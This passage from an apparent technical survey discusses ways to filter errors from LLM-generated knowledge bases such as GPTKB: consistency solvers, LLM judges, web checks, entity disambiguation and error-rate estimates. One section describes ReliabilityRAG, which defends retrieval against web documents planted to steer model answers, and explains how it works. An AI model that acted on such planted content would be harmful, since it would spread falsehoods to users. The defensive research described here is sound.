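| True | False | True | 9 × 1.5 × 0.10 = 1.35 |
| True | True | True | 9 × 0.67 × 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.45 |

The other four combinations score 1.0 or less. If each statement were judged separately, the ones about Bavaria and Austria would pass and the one about Germany would fail. Judging them together keeps the statement about Germany and rejects the one about Austria, because of the model's confidence about Bavaria.

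The number of combinations doubles with each added statement, from eight for three statements to about 134 million for 27. ConCoRD therefore uses a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the combination that violates constraints with the smallest total weight. Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum of these weights.

The same arithmetic can remove a true statement. If the model were 90% confident that Munich is in Tyrol, which is part of Austria, and the other two confidences were swapped, the solver would keep the statements that Munich is in Tyrol and in Austria and reject the statement that it is in Germany. A model tends to be confident in the errors it repeats, so such an error can outweigh the true statements that conflict with it.

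#### Results and limits

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank's yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. ConCoRD raised the F1 (a combination of precision and recall) of the question-answering model Macaw-Large from 0.831 to 0.914. Using the hand-collected rules instead of the NLI model's estimates raised it only to 0.862.

Contradictions alone raised Macaw-Large's score to 0.892, while entailments alone did not help. A larger version of Macaw benefited more from entailments. Its score rose from 0.855 to 0.865 with contradictions alone, to 0.917 with entailments alone and to 0.931 with both. A filter that uses only contradictions could therefore miss most of the benefit for some models.

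The gains were much smaller on Natural Questions, where the relations linked each possible answer to a sentence from a document containing the correct answer. F1 rose by less than 0.02 for all three models tested. An NLI model can probably recognise relations between everyday properties of animals and objects more easily than relations between encyclopaedic facts.

#### Missing halves of symmetric facts

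Marriage is symmetric, so a triple naming B as A's spouse should have a counterpart naming A as B's. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse triples had one. The figure for siblings was 23%, the highest among the 20 most frequent symmetric relations.

A triple could be tested by asking the model for its missing counterpart, although the absence of a counterpart is not a contradiction. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing counterparts of 100 spouse triples. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, nothing in 13% and a wrong name in the rest. If about three quarters of the original triples were true, as in the whole collection, this test would have rejected most of the true ones. Adding the counterpart by rule avoids new mistakes by the model but turns each false marriage into two false triples that agree.

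Earlier processing can also cause rules to fail. The pipeline had merged "founder" with "founder of", which made founding look like a symmetric relation. A program that learned its rules from the collection might infer that a company founded its founder.

### A language model as judge

A language model can also judge each finished triple. This does the same job as the trained discriminator in NeuroComparatives, but without labelled examples.

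*Noise or Nuance* (Clay, Jiménez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2025) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to supply the missing object for 100 subject-relation pairs. The same model then served as the judge, scoring each resulting triple from 0 to 100 three times, and the filter kept triples with an average score of at least 50. The table compares the judge with two other filters applied to the same candidates. Precision is the average share of kept objects that were correct, and recall is the share of correct objects that the system found.

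| Filter | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.310 |
| Judge | 0.438 | 0.305 |
| Rewrite the triple as a sentence and compare meanings | 0.340 | 0.290 |
| Keep objects that appear at least twice | 0.147 | 0.341 |

The judge more than quadrupled precision with almost no loss of recall, and did far better than counting repetitions. But many of the rejected candidates may have been errors introduced by the pipeline rather than false information the model had learned. By default, a language model extracted the answer when a simple text-matching rule found none. Using the rule alone, with no filter, raised precision to 0.268 and left recall at 0.300. The judge would probably have improved those cleaner results less.

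On average, more than half of the objects kept after judging were still wrong. Tan and colleagues' results on self-consistent errors suggest that a model that has learned a falsehood may accept it as readily as it generates it.

Using another model as the judge helps only where its knowledge differs from the generating model's. Kim and colleagues graded models against a judge's answers instead of the correct ones. The judges overestimated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared errors as correct. They underestimated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong. A weak judge could therefore make a strong model's knowledge base worse.

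A judge is most useful for faults visible in the triple itself, such as an IMDb code given as a method. GPTKB v1.5 also contained "children" triples whose objects were sometimes names and sometimes numbers, an inconsistency a judge can detect without facts about the family.

### Evidence from outside the model

A web search can expose a falsehood even if every model repeats it. To check GPTKB v1.5, Hu and colleagues had a program search for the subject and object of each triple, then had a language model read the results and label the triple. The model rated 75.5% of 1,000 triples true and 19.5% false. People checking 100 triples found 75% true and 14% false. The gap in the false rates could be due to chance, or the automatic check may have labelled false some triples that people considered undecidable.

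*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows how much the right evidence can improve error detection. Its questions about scientists combine facts that a model may get right separately but fail to put together. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.58 and SAPLMA, the trained probe, had 0.66. Checking the answers against complete profiles of the scientists gave 0.987. The comparison is unequal because the profiles contained the facts needed to answer the questions, and anyone who already had such profiles for every subject would have little reason to generate a knowledge base.

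Checking statements against outside sources works least well for subjects those sources don't cover, which is where a generated knowledge base has the most to add. Only 43% of the subjects in GPTKB v1.5 had a Wikidata entry, and the automatic check could not verify the existence of 11% of them. Discarding every statement without web support would remove true but obscure facts along with hallucinated ones. A curated source, such as the biomedical graph that Alber and colleagues used, is more trustworthy than the open web but covers less.

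#### When the sources contradict each other

The web also contains falsehoods, and people may plant some of them to influence a model's answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use a contradiction classifier to remove planted documents from search results. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model answers the question once for each document, without seeing the others.
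2. An NLI model compares every pair of answers and marks a pair as contradictory if the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If there is a tie, it prefers the set with higher-ranked documents.
4. The language model answers the question again from that set.

In one example, two of five documents are planted. Documents {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie as the largest consistent sets, and the program keeps the first because document 3 ranks above document 5. For 20 documents there are about a million possible sets, which a computer can search quickly.

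Contradictions are common here, so a threshold of 0.5 is less risky than it would be in a pool of miscellaneous statements. All the answers address the same question, and if three of ten documents are planted, 21 of the 45 pairs (47%) contain one planted and one genuine document. In the earlier example of 27 statements, only 6% of pairs were contradictory.

Shen and colleagues prove that, with a perfect classifier, the method keeps exactly the genuine documents as long as they are in the majority. They also prove a guarantee for an imperfect classifier, assuming that at most a fifth of the documents are planted. Both results assume that genuine documents agree with each other and disagree with planted ones. If most websites repeat the same misconception, they form the largest consistent set, and the method discards pages that correct it.

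A knowledge base could use this rule in place of the one in NeuroComparatives. When two statements contradict only each other, it would keep the one to which the model assigns the higher probability instead of discarding both.

### Separating entities that share a name

Giving each entity its own entry prevents false contradictions like the one between the two John Smiths described earlier. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents GPTKB 2.0, a collection of 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. GPT-5.1 wrote the triples. The project took 70 days and cost $6,992 in model charges.

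GPTKB v1.5 identified each entity by its name, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* shared one entry, and true facts about them could appear to conflict. GPTKB 2.0 gives each entity a number and a short description, and decides which entity a new name refers to as follows:

1. The program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names.
2. GPT-5-mini reads their descriptions and the triple in which the name appeared, then chooses a match, "none of the above" or "unsure".
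3. If there is no match, GPT-5.1 writes a description of the new entity.
4. GPT-5-mini compares that description with those of entities that have exactly the same name. If it still finds no match, the program creates a new entry.

When "Munich" appears among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the triple shows that the name refers to the film. The film then gets its own entry, and its description goes into the prompt when GPT-5.1 generates facts about it.

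This separated 131,990 entities that shared only 41,275 names. It also merged different names for the same entity, which matters just as much to a contradiction filter. If "Munich" and "München" had separate entries, the filter would never compare a population figure in one with a conflicting figure in the other.

The researchers checked by hand 100 of each of the pipeline's three types of decision. All 100 pairs of entities that it kept separate despite their shared name were different. It was right in 98 cases when it linked a name to an existing entity with the same name, and in 91 when it linked two different names. One mistake merged two Italian noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart, so a filter could still find false contradictions between their birth dates or husbands.

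#### Why the accuracy figures are not directly comparable

The two versions of GPTKB differ in much more than how they separate entities.

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the triples | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Rated true by people | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |
| Rated true by a language model | 75.5% of 1,000 | 92.8% of 1,000 |

Chance alone can't explain the gap, since the margins of error for the human ratings are about 8 points for v1.5 and 3 for 2.0. But GPT-5.1 is a newer model and might have produced more accurate triples even with the old method, which nobody has run on it at this scale.

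The checks also differed. For GPTKB 2.0, the language model that rated the triples received a description of each subject and generated its own search queries. Hu and colleagues warn that the descriptions could bias the ratings, because a language model generated them too. Three other judges rated only 76% to 84% of triples true on what they call the bare task, which apparently leaves out the descriptions. In a preliminary test, people who did not see the descriptions rated 83.5% of GPT-5.1's triples true.

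The lower figures show that the rating method could account for a large part of the apparent gain, though they may themselves be wrong. Without a description, a judge might look for facts about the wrong Munich and reject a true triple. A second human rater judged 90% of a subset of 100 triples true and gave the same label as the first rater to 90 of the 100.

### What a contradiction filter could add at this error rate

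If 94.5% of GPTKB 2.0 is true, the other 5.5% amounts to about 2.1 million triples. That share includes triples the rater considered plausible but could not confirm, and only 2% of the sample was plainly false. Suppose that all 5.5% are errors and 60% of them are stable, which are assumptions that favor the filter. By the ceiling formula, even a perfect filter would leave an error rate of 3.4%.

A real filter would do worse because contradictions would be rare. An average entity has about 38 triples, which make 703 pairs, and about two of the triples are false. If 40% of the false triples each conflict with one true triple, there are about 0.8 real contradictions per entity. At the rates used earlier for a threshold of 0.99 (50% recall and 0.3% false alarms), the classifier would flag about 0.4 real contradictions and 2.1 false ones per entity.

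If the filter discarded both triples in each flagged pair, it would remove about five of the 38, of which fewer than one would be false. The error rate would fall from 5.5% to about 4.4%, but the knowledge base would lose about an eighth of its true triples. A contradiction here would usually involve one false statement and one true one, whereas it often involved two false statements when errors were common.

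There may be even fewer contradictions to find, because GPT-5.1 wrote the triples about each entity in one response, where it was unlikely to give the same person two birth dates. A filter could find more contradictions if the model generated several responses per entity. The filter could also avoid most false alarms by comparing only triples that have the same subject and a relation with a single correct value.

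The filter could also send the triples it flags to a web search instead of deleting them, so the true ones could stay in the knowledge base. With the same assumed rates, the flagged triples would make up about 13% of the collection but contain about 31% of its errors. Checking them would therefore find more than twice as many errors as checking the same number of triples chosen at random.
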